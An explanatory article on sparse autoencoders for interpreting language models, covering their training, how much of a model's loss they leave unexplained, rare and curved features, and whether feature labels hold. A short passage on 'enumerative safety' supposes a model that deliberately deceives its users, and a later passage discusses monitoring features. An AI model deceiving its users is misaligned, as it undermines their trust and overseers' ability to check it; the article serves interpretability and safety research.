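# Sparse autoencoders for debugging and steering language models, and how much of the model they leave unexplained

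## What a sparse autoencoder is and what it was meant to achieve

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal state of a language model to make that state readable. It takes the list of numbers that the model holds at one point in its computation and rewrites it as a sum of a few components, drawn from a set of thousands or millions. Many of these components correspond to something a person can name, such as Arabic text, a famous bridge or an error in a computer program. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the computations inside a neural network produce its outputs. The first influential results on language models date from 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies.

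### Inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The standard measure of its prediction error is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token, averaged over a large body of text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.7, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss.

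A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. Each token enters as a list of numbers, and each layer computes two updates to that list. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. Both steps add their results to the list instead of replacing it, so the list is a running total that all later layers can read. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, following *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). In Pythia-70M, a small open model often used in early SAE work, the residual stream holds 512 numbers per token.

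An activation is the list of numbers a model holds at one layer while it processes one token. SAE researchers usually take activations from the residual stream, though some use the output of an attention step or the inside of an MLP.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Researchers cannot read off what a language model is doing by labelling its neurons, the individual numbers inside an MLP, one by one, because most neurons do not stand for a single concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The same problem appears in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with about 307,000 neurons. When GPT-4 wrote short explanations for these neurons, only 5,203 of the explanations captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's behaviour,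 according to the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*.

Neurons respond to unrelated situations partly because doing so can lower the training loss, as Bricken and colleagues show with a small calculation. Suppose a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and its text contains four equally common situations, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model predicts perfectly there and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for a loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires in two unrelated situations, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.7.

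The more general explanation, which motivates SAEs, combines two hypotheses. One, the linear representation hypothesis, is that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that the concept is more strongly present the further an activation extends along that direction. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives roughly the list for "queen".

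According to the superposition hypothesis, a model stores more such directions than its activations have dimensions. A 512-dimensional space can hold at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles. Because these directions overlap slightly, they interfere, and the presence of one concept looks like the faint presence of others. This interference does little harm if most concepts are absent most of the time, as they are in language. Very few tokens have anything to do with the Byzantine Empire, for example.

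Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that this can happen. They trained tiny networks to compress several input quantities into fewer numbers and then recover them. A network compressing five quantities into two numbers kept only the two most important quantities as long as all five were usually present. Once most of the quantities were usually zero, the network began to store extra ones, at first in pairs that pointed in exactly opposite directions. For example, a single number can hold the first quantity minus the second, so that a positive value means the first is present and a negative value means the second is. This fails only when both are present, which is rare. Elhage and colleagues added that it was very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks.

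### How the autoencoder works

Suppose both hypotheses hold. Each activation is then approximately a sum of a few concept directions, and the task is to find those directions without knowing the concepts in advance. An SAE attempts this with two simple steps. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a strength for every direction in its set:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

Here E is a matrix of learned weights, b is a list of learned offsets (biases), and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the strengths:

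x̂ = Df + c

Each column of the matrix D is one direction, and c is another learned offset. A feature is one of these directions together with the rule for when it is active. A feature is active when its strength is above zero. Some papers call features latents. All the features of one SAE form its dictionary.

Training adjusts E, D, b and c over a very large number of activations so as to minimise

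L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the squared size of the reconstruction error, the difference between the true activation and the SAE's version of it. The second is a sparsity penalty (the L1 penalty), which grows in proportion to each strength and so pushes most strengths to zero. The number λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Researchers also fix the length of each direction, usually at one, or adjust the penalty to account for length. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

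A two-dimensional example shows the whole process. The activation is (3, 1), the dictionary has three features, and c is zero. For simplicity, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder.

| Feature direction | Match with (3, 1) | Bias | Strength after ReLU | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6 | −0.6 | 2 | (1.2, 1.6) |
| (1, 0) | 3 | −1.5 | 1.5 | (1.5, 0) |
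| (0, 1) | 1 | −1.5 | 0 | (0, 0) |

The contributions add up to a reconstruction of (2.7, 1.6), which leaves an error of (0.3, −0.6). The squared error is 0.45. With λ at 0.1, the penalty on a total strength of 3.5 is 0.35, so the loss is 0.80. The two active directions could have reproduced (3, 1) exactly, with strengths of 1.25 and 2.25 and the same penalty. The encoder missed that solution because it computes each strength in a single pass and does not search for the best combination. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and a few active features generally cannot match them exactly even with the best strengths.

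Bricken and colleagues chose this crude encoder because more powerful algorithms for the same problem scale poorly to billions of activations. They also worried that those algorithms might recover information that is present in an activation but that the model's own layers, which are about as simple as the encoder, could never extract.

The L1 penalty makes the SAE underestimate how strongly features are active. This happens even in the ideal case where an activation of length a lies along a single feature's direction. If the SAE assigns that feature strength f, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this shrinkage in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, and avoid it by separating the decision about which features are active from the estimate of how strong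 they are. Two later variants are now common. TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) present in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths for each activation. JumpReLU, introduced by Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) in *Jumping Ahead*, gives each feature a learned threshold, sets strengths below it to zero and leaves those above it unchanged.

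Dictionaries grew quickly. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations from a one-layer model with 512 neurons. Seven months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) reported dictionaries of up to 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. They found that fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and that about 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4 and reduced the share of dead features to 7% with better training methods.

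However, the training loss does not measure whether features are meaningful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature each, by having a separate direction for every possible activation, and it would explain nothing. Researchers also don't know whether a correct set of features exists. When researchers at Anthropic (*Circuits Updates*, 2024) tried related methods on small networks that recognise handwritten digits, they found interpretable features but no sign of a natural number of them, such as a point beyond which extra features stopped helping much. They left open whether features are real units of the model's computation or just a useful abstraction.

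### Labels and probes

Training produces a direction and activation strengths for each feature, but no name. To name a feature, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and look for what those texts have in common. The result is a concept, a human idea such as "legal terms", which is distinct from the feature it is meant to describe.

People cannot label thousands or millions of features by hand, so language models do most of the labelling. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) uses a procedure in which a language model reads sample texts on which a feature is active and writes a short description. A language model then uses only the description to predict how active the feature will be on other texts. The correlation between predicted and actual activity is the feature's interpretability score.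 The first five features in one of the paper's dictionaries give a fair impression of the results, because their order is arbitrary. Among them, "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, meaning that predicted activity tended to be slightly higher where actual activity was lower.

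Labels based on the strongest examples also tend to be too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a description covering every use of "stop" still scored well. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore treat a label as a hypothesis to be tested on texts that should activate the feature and on texts that should not.

Even so, the features were easier to interpret than neurons. When Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons, the features had clearly higher interpretability scores on average. For 82% of the features they checked, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so most of these features did not simply duplicate an earlier neuron. Cunningham and colleagues also found an advantage over neurons and over several standard statistical methods, although in their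 small models this advantage shrank in later layers and had almost vanished by the last.

A probe, an older tool than the SAE, is a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled activations to detect a concept they have already chosen. To build one for happy sentiment, they would collect activations from happy and unhappy texts and fit a weight to each entry in the activation vector, so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. Years of work with probes had shown that activations contain much accessible information, including parts of speech and which noun a pronoun refers to, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) recount in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. Unlike a probe, an SAE can be trained without a chosen concept or labelled examples.

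A successful probe can also mislead. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gives the example of an image model with detectors for snouts, fur and eyes in one layer and a dog-head detector in the next. A probe on the earlier layer would detect dogs very accurately, even though that layer has no dog detector.

### The two hopes

The most ambitious reason for building SAEs was safety. Developers would like to know that a model will never deliberately deceive its users, but testing cannot establish this because it covers only the situations that somebody thought to try. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that a complete list of a model's features might get around this problem. Researchers could find the dangerous features on the list and make claims about everything the model can do, including things that nobody had thought to look for. Cunningham and colleagues call this goal "enumerative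 safety".

For this check, Elhage and colleagues had in mind claims about how a model uses its features, for example that no feature related to deception plays a part in certain specified computations. Checking that the model has no deception feature at all would not work, because any model that knows much about the world needs to represent deception, if only to follow the plot of a novel. The check depends on the list of features being complete, since a missing feature could be the dangerous one. Olah, who led much of the early work at Anthropic, described the idea as "vague, highly speculative" and said it had a significant chance of not working.

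Researchers also hoped to put sparse autoencoders to practical use. Bricken and colleagues wrote that a good dictionary would let people measure how much a feature contributed to a particular output, monitor when a chosen feature was active, and change the model's behaviour predictably by changing a feature's strength. These uses require good features for the behaviour in question and a reasonable account of the layer, but not a complete inventory of its features. Researchers disagree about how incomplete the inventory can be.

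Cunningham and colleagues ran an early test of this kind of use. They took sentences in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone, so the model should continue with "Bob". They ran the model on a variant that replaced "Bob" with "Vanessa", recorded the feature strengths, and copied a few of them into the original run. This moved the model's predictions towards those for the variant, and it took fewer copies than with principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the main axes along which data vary. The predictions never fully matched those for the variant, and the gap was larger for sparser dictionaries, which reconstructed the activations less accurately.

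## How much of a model's loss the features account for

An SAE's reconstruction of an activation almost always differs from the original, and any method that uses the features works only on the part they reproduce. Researchers measure that part in three main ways, and the results can differ widely. By one measure, a large SAE trained on GPT-4 preserved 98% of the model's performance, but by another, it reduced GPT-4 to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

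### Three measures

Variance explained compares the SAE with a trivial competitor that outputs the average activation, x̄, every time:

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

A perfect SAE scores 100%, the trivial baseline scores zero, and an SAE that does worse than the baseline scores below zero. The score doesn't reflect how the model uses the activation, so an error in a direction that has no effect on later layers counts as much as an equally large error in a direction that determines the next word.

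Loss recovered takes the model's behaviour into account. Researchers replace the activation at one layer with the SAE's version, let the remaining layers run as usual and record the cross-entropy loss. They then place the result on a scale between the normal loss and the loss when they delete the activation by setting all its entries to zero. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, give the standard formula:

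loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − normal loss) / (loss with deletion − normal loss)

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.00 normally, 10.00 with the activation deleted, and 2.16 with the activation replaced by the SAE's reconstruction. The SAE raises the loss by 0.16, which is 2% of the 8.00 increase from deleting the activation, so it recovers 98% of the loss.

That score is high partly because the baseline is very easy to beat. Deleting the residual stream at one layer destroys everything the earlier layers computed, so even a poor reconstruction can get a high score, as Gao and colleagues point out. If deletion had raised the loss to only 4.00, the same SAE would have scored 92%.

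Gao and colleagues prefer to measure how much training compute a model with the same loss would have needed. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, roughly as a power of compute. If the exponent is −0.05, the 8% increase in loss from the SAE in the example is equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of 1.08²⁰, or about 4.7. The model with the SAE inserted therefore predicts text about as well as a model trained with a fifth of the compute. This comparison is also limited, because it only covers average prediction, and the larger model with the SAE may fail on different things than the smaller model does.

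These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how many features are active. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, that recover 99.5% of the loss after training on 5 million random tokens and 99.7% after 500 million. But these SAEs use about 1,700 and 1,900 active features per token to describe activations that contain only 2,304 numbers, so they hardly simplify the activations.

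### The first large dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. All three explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 active features per token. The share of dead features rose with dictionary size, from 2% to 35% to 65%, leaving about 12 million working features in the largest.

Gao and colleagues' sparse autoencoder for GPT-4, which has 16 million features, recovered 98.2% of the loss. But when it was inserted at a single layer, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute. Both figures include the contribution of every feature, even those that nobody can label.

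Both teams also studied how quickly the gap closes as SAEs grow. Templeton and colleagues found that the SAE's training loss fell approximately as a power of the compute they spent, as long as they divided it well between more features and longer training. Gao and colleagues found a similar curve, but it fitted their results much better once they added a constant. For SAEs trained on GPT-4, the unexplained fraction of the variance was about

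0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

where C is the SAE's training compute as a fraction of the compute that went into GPT-4. The second term shrinks very slowly, and halving it takes almost 4,000 times as much compute. The first term does not shrink at all. The formula implies that an SAE trained with as much compute as GPT-4 itself would still leave about 15% of the variance unexplained, although this extrapolates far beyond the SAEs that Gao and colleagues trained.

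Gao and colleagues fitted another formula, whose constant depends on the number of active features, to SAEs trained until they stopped improving. It implies that even an unlimited dictionary would leave about 20% of the variance unexplained with 32 active features and about 16% with 512. The two formulas disagree about this floor, so neither gives a dependable estimate of what SAEs can never explain. Gao and colleagues had been unsure whether there should be a floor at all. They suggested that activations may contain structure that an SAE's sparse sums can't represent or, in the extreme case, plain noise.

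Larger language models are harder to explain with sparse autoencoders. In a series of models built like GPT-4, the larger ones needed larger dictionaries to reach the same autoencoder error, and that error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew.

### Recent figures, and why variance explained can mislead

Researchers have since published SAEs for many more models, but a few extreme activations can distort the variance figures. Language models often produce huge values in a few entries of an activation at particular tokens, especially the first token of a text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that these "massive activations" can cause up to 99.9% of the variance to lie along one direction. An SAE reproduces this direction almost perfectly, which hides its errors in other directions.

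If 99% of the variance lies along the dominant direction, and the SAE reproduces that part exactly but misses 30% of the remaining 1%, it explains 99.7% of the total variance. Delisle and Tan found a more extreme case in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. Their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

The model depends on the dominant direction, which helps it direct attention between tokens. When Delisle and Tan replaced the direction's value in Qwen2.5-7B with its average, the loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44. This probably helps explain why deletion is an easy baseline to beat when measuring loss recovered, since deleting an activation removes the dominant direction along with everything else. An SAE can avoid most of that damage by reconstructing that one direction accurately, even if it doesn't represent many concepts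 well.

An SAE can explain less variance than another and still give the model a lower loss. Delisle and Tan rescaled Qwen2.5-7B activations to make the variation in different directions more equal, then trained SAEs on them. These SAEs had 2.4 times the total error of standard ones, but the model's loss was lower with them inserted (2.46, compared with 2.50 for the standard SAEs). They were somewhat less accurate in the dominant direction but more accurate in other directions.

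*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports another mismatch between reconstruction error and added loss. Its SAEs left similar shares of variance unexplained whether they reconstructed the residual stream, attention outputs or MLP outputs, but the residual-stream SAEs raised the model's loss more. This makes sense because later layers read everything from the residual stream, whereas an MLP output is only one addition to it. The team gave some SAEs a short extra round of training that also penalised changes in the model's predictions. The two measures agree better when little else varies. Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error and added loss followed a regular curve as dictionary size changed and the number of active features stayed fixed.

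Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 (December 2025) has SAEs for every size of Gemma 3 up to 27 billion parameters. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, provides SAEs for seven models, with roughly 32,000 to 128,000 features each and almost no dead features. Delisle and Tan tested SAEs from these two collections and the older Gemma Scope and Llama Scope on Wikipedia text. The table gives one middle-layer example from each collection.

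| SAE collection | Model | Features | Active per token | Variance unexplained | Unexplained outside the dominant direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2 9B | 131,000 | 58 | 17.5% | 27.2% |
| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | 131,000 | 35 | 31.8% | 32.5% |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3 1B | 66,000 | 60 | 11.3% | 24.8% |
| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Qwen3-8B | 66,000 | 50 | 32.9% | 33.7% |

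The models and the numbers of active features differ, so the table is not a ranking. Still, the last column varies much less than the one before it and shows no large improvement between 2024 and 2026. Across all the layers and dictionary sizes that Delisle and Tan tested in these collections, the figure in the last column ranged from about 11% to 44%.

The Qwen-Scope row leaves out the 0.8% of tokens with extreme activations, because the Qwen team excluded them from training. On complete text, one of its SAEs for an early layer did slightly worse than simply using the average activation. Excluding extreme activations gives a fairer picture of ordinary tokens, but an SAE trained without them cannot safely replace the activation at every token. When Delisle and Tan trained their own SAEs for Qwen2.5-7B this way and inserted them at all tokens, the loss was 2.87, compared with 2.50 for standard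 SAEs.

Delisle and Tan closed part of the gap by subtracting the dominant direction from each activation, training the SAE on the remainder and adding the direction back afterwards. This reduced the error outside the dominant direction by 34% in Qwen2.5-7B, but by less than 5% in the other models they tested. Even standard SAEs with 64 active features did better than principal component analysis with 64 components, so the features capture structure that the simpler method misses. These SAEs still left 12% to 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

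### What the error consists of

One open problem that McDougall and colleagues list is how much SAEs miss and how much this matters in practice. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the missing part in the most detail, in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They call the variation in activations that an SAE does not explain "dark matter", and they divide the reconstruction error into a part that a linear map can predict from the activation and a nonlinear remainder.

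This division is informative because different failures of the SAE can leave different kinds of error. Suppose an activation has three entries, (a, b, c), each standing for one concept, and the dictionary has no feature for the third. The SAE outputs (a, b, 0), so the error is (0, 0, c). A linear map can compute this error exactly from the activation by copying the third entry. Missing features therefore tend to leave linearly predictable errors. If the dictionary instead has all three features but the encoder drops any with a strength below 1, the third entry of the error is c when c is below 1 and zero otherwise. No linear map can reproduce that rule exactly.

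Engels and colleagues fitted their maps on 150,000 activations and tested them on another 97,000, using published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The maps predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the SAE. The size of the error was easier to predict, usually with 70% to 95% of its variation explained. Larger SAEs made their biggest errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller SAEs.

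As dictionaries grew, the total error fell, and a linear map could predict a smaller share of it. In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues examined most closely, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant for a given number of active features. With invented numbers, a small dictionary might leave 20% of the variance unexplained, half of it linearly predictable, and a larger one might leave 14%, with 30% of it linearly predictable. The nonlinear part is about 10% of the variance in both cases. This nonlinear error is a plausible source of much of the constant in Gao and colleagues' formulas. The pattern may not be universal, because in some other layers the nonlinear part fell somewhat as dictionaries grew.

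The nonlinear part of the error contains information that the model uses, rather than just random noise that later layers ignore. Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error to the SAE's version of the activation and inserted the result into Gemma 2 9B. Each part restored the model's performance roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part may have had a slightly larger effect.

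The nonlinear part may still contain some ordinary features. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of one SAE's error, choosing a case where the two parts were about equal in size. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part. Features from the linear part also scored about five percentage points higher on interpretability. These differences are in the expected direction but too small to show that the two parts are entirely different in kind.

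Engels and colleagues tested whether the simple encoder, which computes every strength in a single pass, caused the error. They kept the feature directions fixed and replaced the encoder with an algorithm that searches step by step for a good combination. The unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed, so choosing better strengths for the same directions is not enough to eliminate it.

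### Concepts too rare for the dictionary

Missing features account for at least some of the linear part. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs, as O'Neill and colleagues recount. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) reports that Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods but not for smaller places such as coffee shops and street intersections.

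The training objective explains why. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) describes a simplified case in which each concept is either present or absent. Whenever a concept is present, the SAE incurs an error of 1 if it has no feature for the concept and a smaller sparsity penalty λ if it does. Adding a feature for a concept that occurs on a fraction p of tokens therefore lowers the average loss by p(1 − λ), so an SAE with N features minimizes its average loss by representing the N most common concepts.

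In this simplified case, a dictionary of n features can cover only the n most common concepts. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the thousandth most common word is about a thousand times rarer than the most common one. If the same holds for concepts, one that is ten times rarer needs a dictionary ten times larger. Templeton and colleagues found a systematic relationship between how often a concept occurs and the dictionary size needed to give it a feature. Muhamed and colleagues infer from those results that a concept occurring once in a billion tokens may need a dictionary of a billion features. Such a concept has almost no effect on the average loss, however important it is when it occurs.

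The same reasoning gives a scaling law. If the frequency of the i-th most common concept is proportional to 1/i^(1+α), the total frequency of the concepts without features falls in proportion to 1/N^α, where N is the number of features. With α at 0.5, halving that total takes four times as many features. The total still shrinks towards zero as N grows, so rare concepts can explain why progress is slow, but not why some loss would remain unexplained however many features were added.

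### Curved features

Some concepts may not correspond to a single direction. A quantity that repeats, such as the day of the week, fits more naturally on a circle, which needs two dimensions. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work that found circular representations in two open models, Mistral and Llama. Michaud and colleagues use the term "feature manifold" for a feature that occupies a curve or surface of this kind.

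An SAE can approximate a circle with straight directions, and adding more directions can improve the approximation. Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs with different numbers of features to reconstruct points on a circle. With four features, each was active over a large arc. With 24, each was active over a short arc, fewer were active at once, and the training loss was slightly lower. The loss kept falling until the SAE had dozens of features for this one circle.

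This could waste much of a large dictionary. If a manifold is common enough, dividing it more finely may lower the training loss by more than adding a feature for a rare concept. Michaud and colleagues modelled the trade-off by assuming that the loss on a manifold falls as 1/n^β when the SAE uses n features for it. If β is larger than α, the number of distinct concepts that the SAE finds grows in proportion to the dictionary. If β is smaller, the number grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α at 0.5 and β at 0.1, a dictionary ten times larger finds only about five times as many concepts. In one of their simulations, one common manifold took up so much of a dictionary of 100 million features that the SAE found only 3 million concepts.

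Nobody knows whether this happens in real language models, because α and β are both unknown, but Michaud and colleagues found evidence that it may not. When they let the points vary in distance from the centre as well as in angle, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra features much earlier. Real concepts often vary in strength as well as in kind, so this version may be more realistic.

### Dictionaries for a single subject

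If SAEs lack features for some concepts because those concepts are rare in the training data, one remedy is to train on text where they are common. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from Gemma 2 as it processed about 195,000 medical questions and answers, or some 50 million tokens. At each level of sparsity, these SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more of the variance than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs, and loss recovered was also higher. The remaining error was smaller, and a linear map could predict less of it, as one would expect if the medical SAEs had learned features that the general-purpose ones lacked.

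The medical SAEs' features also had different labels, including infectious mononucleosis, taste sensations and the hair cells of the inner ear. For comparison, O'Neill and colleagues listed Gemma Scope features that included the word "often", the articles "a" and "an", and variations of the word "get".

The comparison favours the medical SAEs, because Gemma Scope's features have to cover all subjects. O'Neill and colleagues also put their questions into a uniform format, which reduced the variety that the SAEs had to represent. The results therefore show that a modest dictionary can cover one subject much better than Gemma Scope does, but not how well it would represent other kinds of medical text.

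Muhamed and colleagues specialised a general SAE for physics. They started with 9,200 tokens from physics papers, searched a large collection of web pages for related passages, and continued training the SAE on the 13.9 million tokens they found. With the same number of active features, the specialised SAE did less damage to the model's predictions on physics papers than an SAE they had trained further on the whole collection. Its features also covered more of the rare words in those papers.

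The choice of training text made a large difference. When Muhamed and colleagues selected passages by matching keywords, the SAE did fairly well on physics papers but much worse on physics questions written as instructions. Selecting passages with similar meaning worked better on both. Training repeatedly on the original 9,200 tokens improved results on the papers but worsened them on the instructions, which suggests the SAE was learning the style of the papers as well as their content.

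Specialised dictionaries are useful when people know which subject they care about. They help much less with the original hope of listing all of a model's concepts, because someone has to choose the subject, which requires suspecting where the missing concepts are.

### Errors at several layers

The loss figures above come from replacing the activation at one layer, but a full account of a model would have to cover every layer. If researchers replace activations at several layers at once, each SAE after the first receives an activation that earlier replacements have altered, and it adds its own error. If the SAEs replace the residual stream at every token, information missing from the reconstructions at one layer is lost to all later layers, because attention to other tokens also reads only altered activations.

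In the earlier example, suppose that replacing any one layer adds 0.16 to a loss of 2.00, and that the damage from ten layers adds up. The loss is then 3.60. Loss recovered is still 80%, but with the same exponent of −0.05, the equivalent training compute falls to less than a hundred-thousandth of the original. The real damage could be smaller than this sum if the SAEs at different layers miss the same information, since the model can lose it only once. It could also be larger, because each SAE after the first processes altered activations unlike those in its training data.

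SAEs at neighbouring points in the model capture little of what a given SAE misses. Engels and colleagues tried to predict the error of an SAE at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B from the SAE reconstructions of the components that feed into it, and could explain at most about 10% of the error.

Researchers who trace a computation through several layers can keep errors from accumulating by adding the reconstruction error back at each layer. The model then behaves exactly as it normally would, but every step of the computation includes an unlabelled error term. Engels and colleagues note that these terms are large and make the resulting explanations harder to interpret.

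Another approach is to train one dictionary on several layers together. A concept may be spread over several layers, and separate SAEs then give an incomplete or repetitive picture of it. Gemma Scope 2 therefore includes dictionaries that cover four layers of each model at once. It also includes cross-layer transcoders, which use shared features to approximate the computation of the MLPs throughout a model instead of reconstructing activations. These take a lot of compute because their number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers, and McDougall and colleagues trained them only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

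## Whether a feature means what its label says

People who use features to monitor, change or debug a model rely on the features' labels as well as on the accuracy of the reconstruction. A label such as "Golden Gate Bridge" can make four claims:

- Specificity: whenever the feature is active, the text has to do with the bridge.
- Sensitivity: whenever the text has to do with the bridge, the feature is active.
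- Influence: changing the feature's strength changes the model's output in a way that has to do with the bridge.
- Model's own unit: the model itself computes with this feature, so it is more than a convenient way for people to divide up activations.

Some of these claims can be true of a feature while others are false. For example, a feature can be specific but not sensitive, like a smoke alarm that never goes off without a fire but misses half of all fires.

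### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Templeton and colleagues measured specificity by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 examples on which the feature was active. A rating of 0 meant the text was unrelated to the bridge, and a 3 meant the label fitted it cleanly. Ratings were consistently high where the feature was strongly active. They fell where it was less active, and the examples there included other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and tourist attractions.

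Weak activations are much more common than strong ones. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 online critique, objects to naming a feature after its strongest examples. It estimates by eye from the published graph that the label fits less than 10% of the feature's activations.

The weak activations may reflect how confident the model is that the bridge is relevant, interference between overlapping directions, or a slightly wrong label. Templeton and colleagues point out that the strongest activations affect the model's behaviour most, so poor specificity at low strengths may do little harm in steering. It is a bigger problem for monitoring. A monitor that flags any activation of a "code error" feature will raise many false alarms, and one with a higher threshold will miss errors that activate the feature only weakly.

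Finding a good label for a feature can take a lot of work. Templeton and colleagues labelled one feature "errors in code" after testing it on several kinds of input. It was active on the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in a Python program, on the same mistake in two other programming languages, and on division by zero, so it wasn't specific to Python typos. It was inactive on "rihgt" in an English sentence. They suspected that the dictionary has many other features for particular kinds of error.

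Sensitivity is harder to measure because it requires a fair sample of all the text about a concept. As a basic check, Templeton and colleagues tested the Golden Gate Bridge feature on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages. In every language, it had the highest average activation of any feature. This is encouraging, but these sentences refer to the bridge about as clearly as any text could.

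"Scaling Monosemanticity" tested the influence of its Golden Gate Bridge feature by clamping it to ten times its maximum observed strength, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This effect fits the label, but it is weaker evidence of what the feature does at the strengths it reaches in ordinary text.

### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries often divide concepts more finely, which researchers call feature splitting. A small dictionary might have one feature for punctuation marks, and a larger one might have separate features for full stops, commas and question marks. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, describe a published SAE for Gemma 2 2B with separate features for words that start with a lower-case "l" and a capital "L". They consider this kind of splitting fairly harmless, because people can easily find both features. Bussmann,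 Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, are more concerned, because the model may well use the general concept of a punctuation mark, and the larger dictionary no longer has a feature for it.

Splitting also makes it hard to tell which concepts a dictionary covers. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* took 22 safety-related features from Templeton and colleagues' dictionary of 1 million features, looked for counterparts in the dictionary of 34 million, and found only seven. A feature for the steps in building a nuclear weapon, for example, had no counterpart. But the search covered only the features Templeton and colleagues had chosen to list, and one commenter was fairly confident that a full search would find more.

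Absorption is a less visible fault, in which a general feature appears to track a concept but doesn't activate in some cases because a more specific feature activates instead. In another SAE for Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that was active on most words starting with "S" but not on "short", where a separate feature for that word was active.

The sparsity penalty can make a general feature stay silent when a more specific one is active. Suppose the activation for "short" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length one, one for "starts with S" and the other for the word itself. Two separate features can reproduce the activation with strengths of 1 each, for a penalty of 2λ. A single feature along their sum reproduces it equally well with a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The SAE therefore gets a lower loss if the "short" feature includes "starts with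 S" and the general feature stays silent. This can happen whenever one concept always comes with another, as "comma" does with "punctuation mark".

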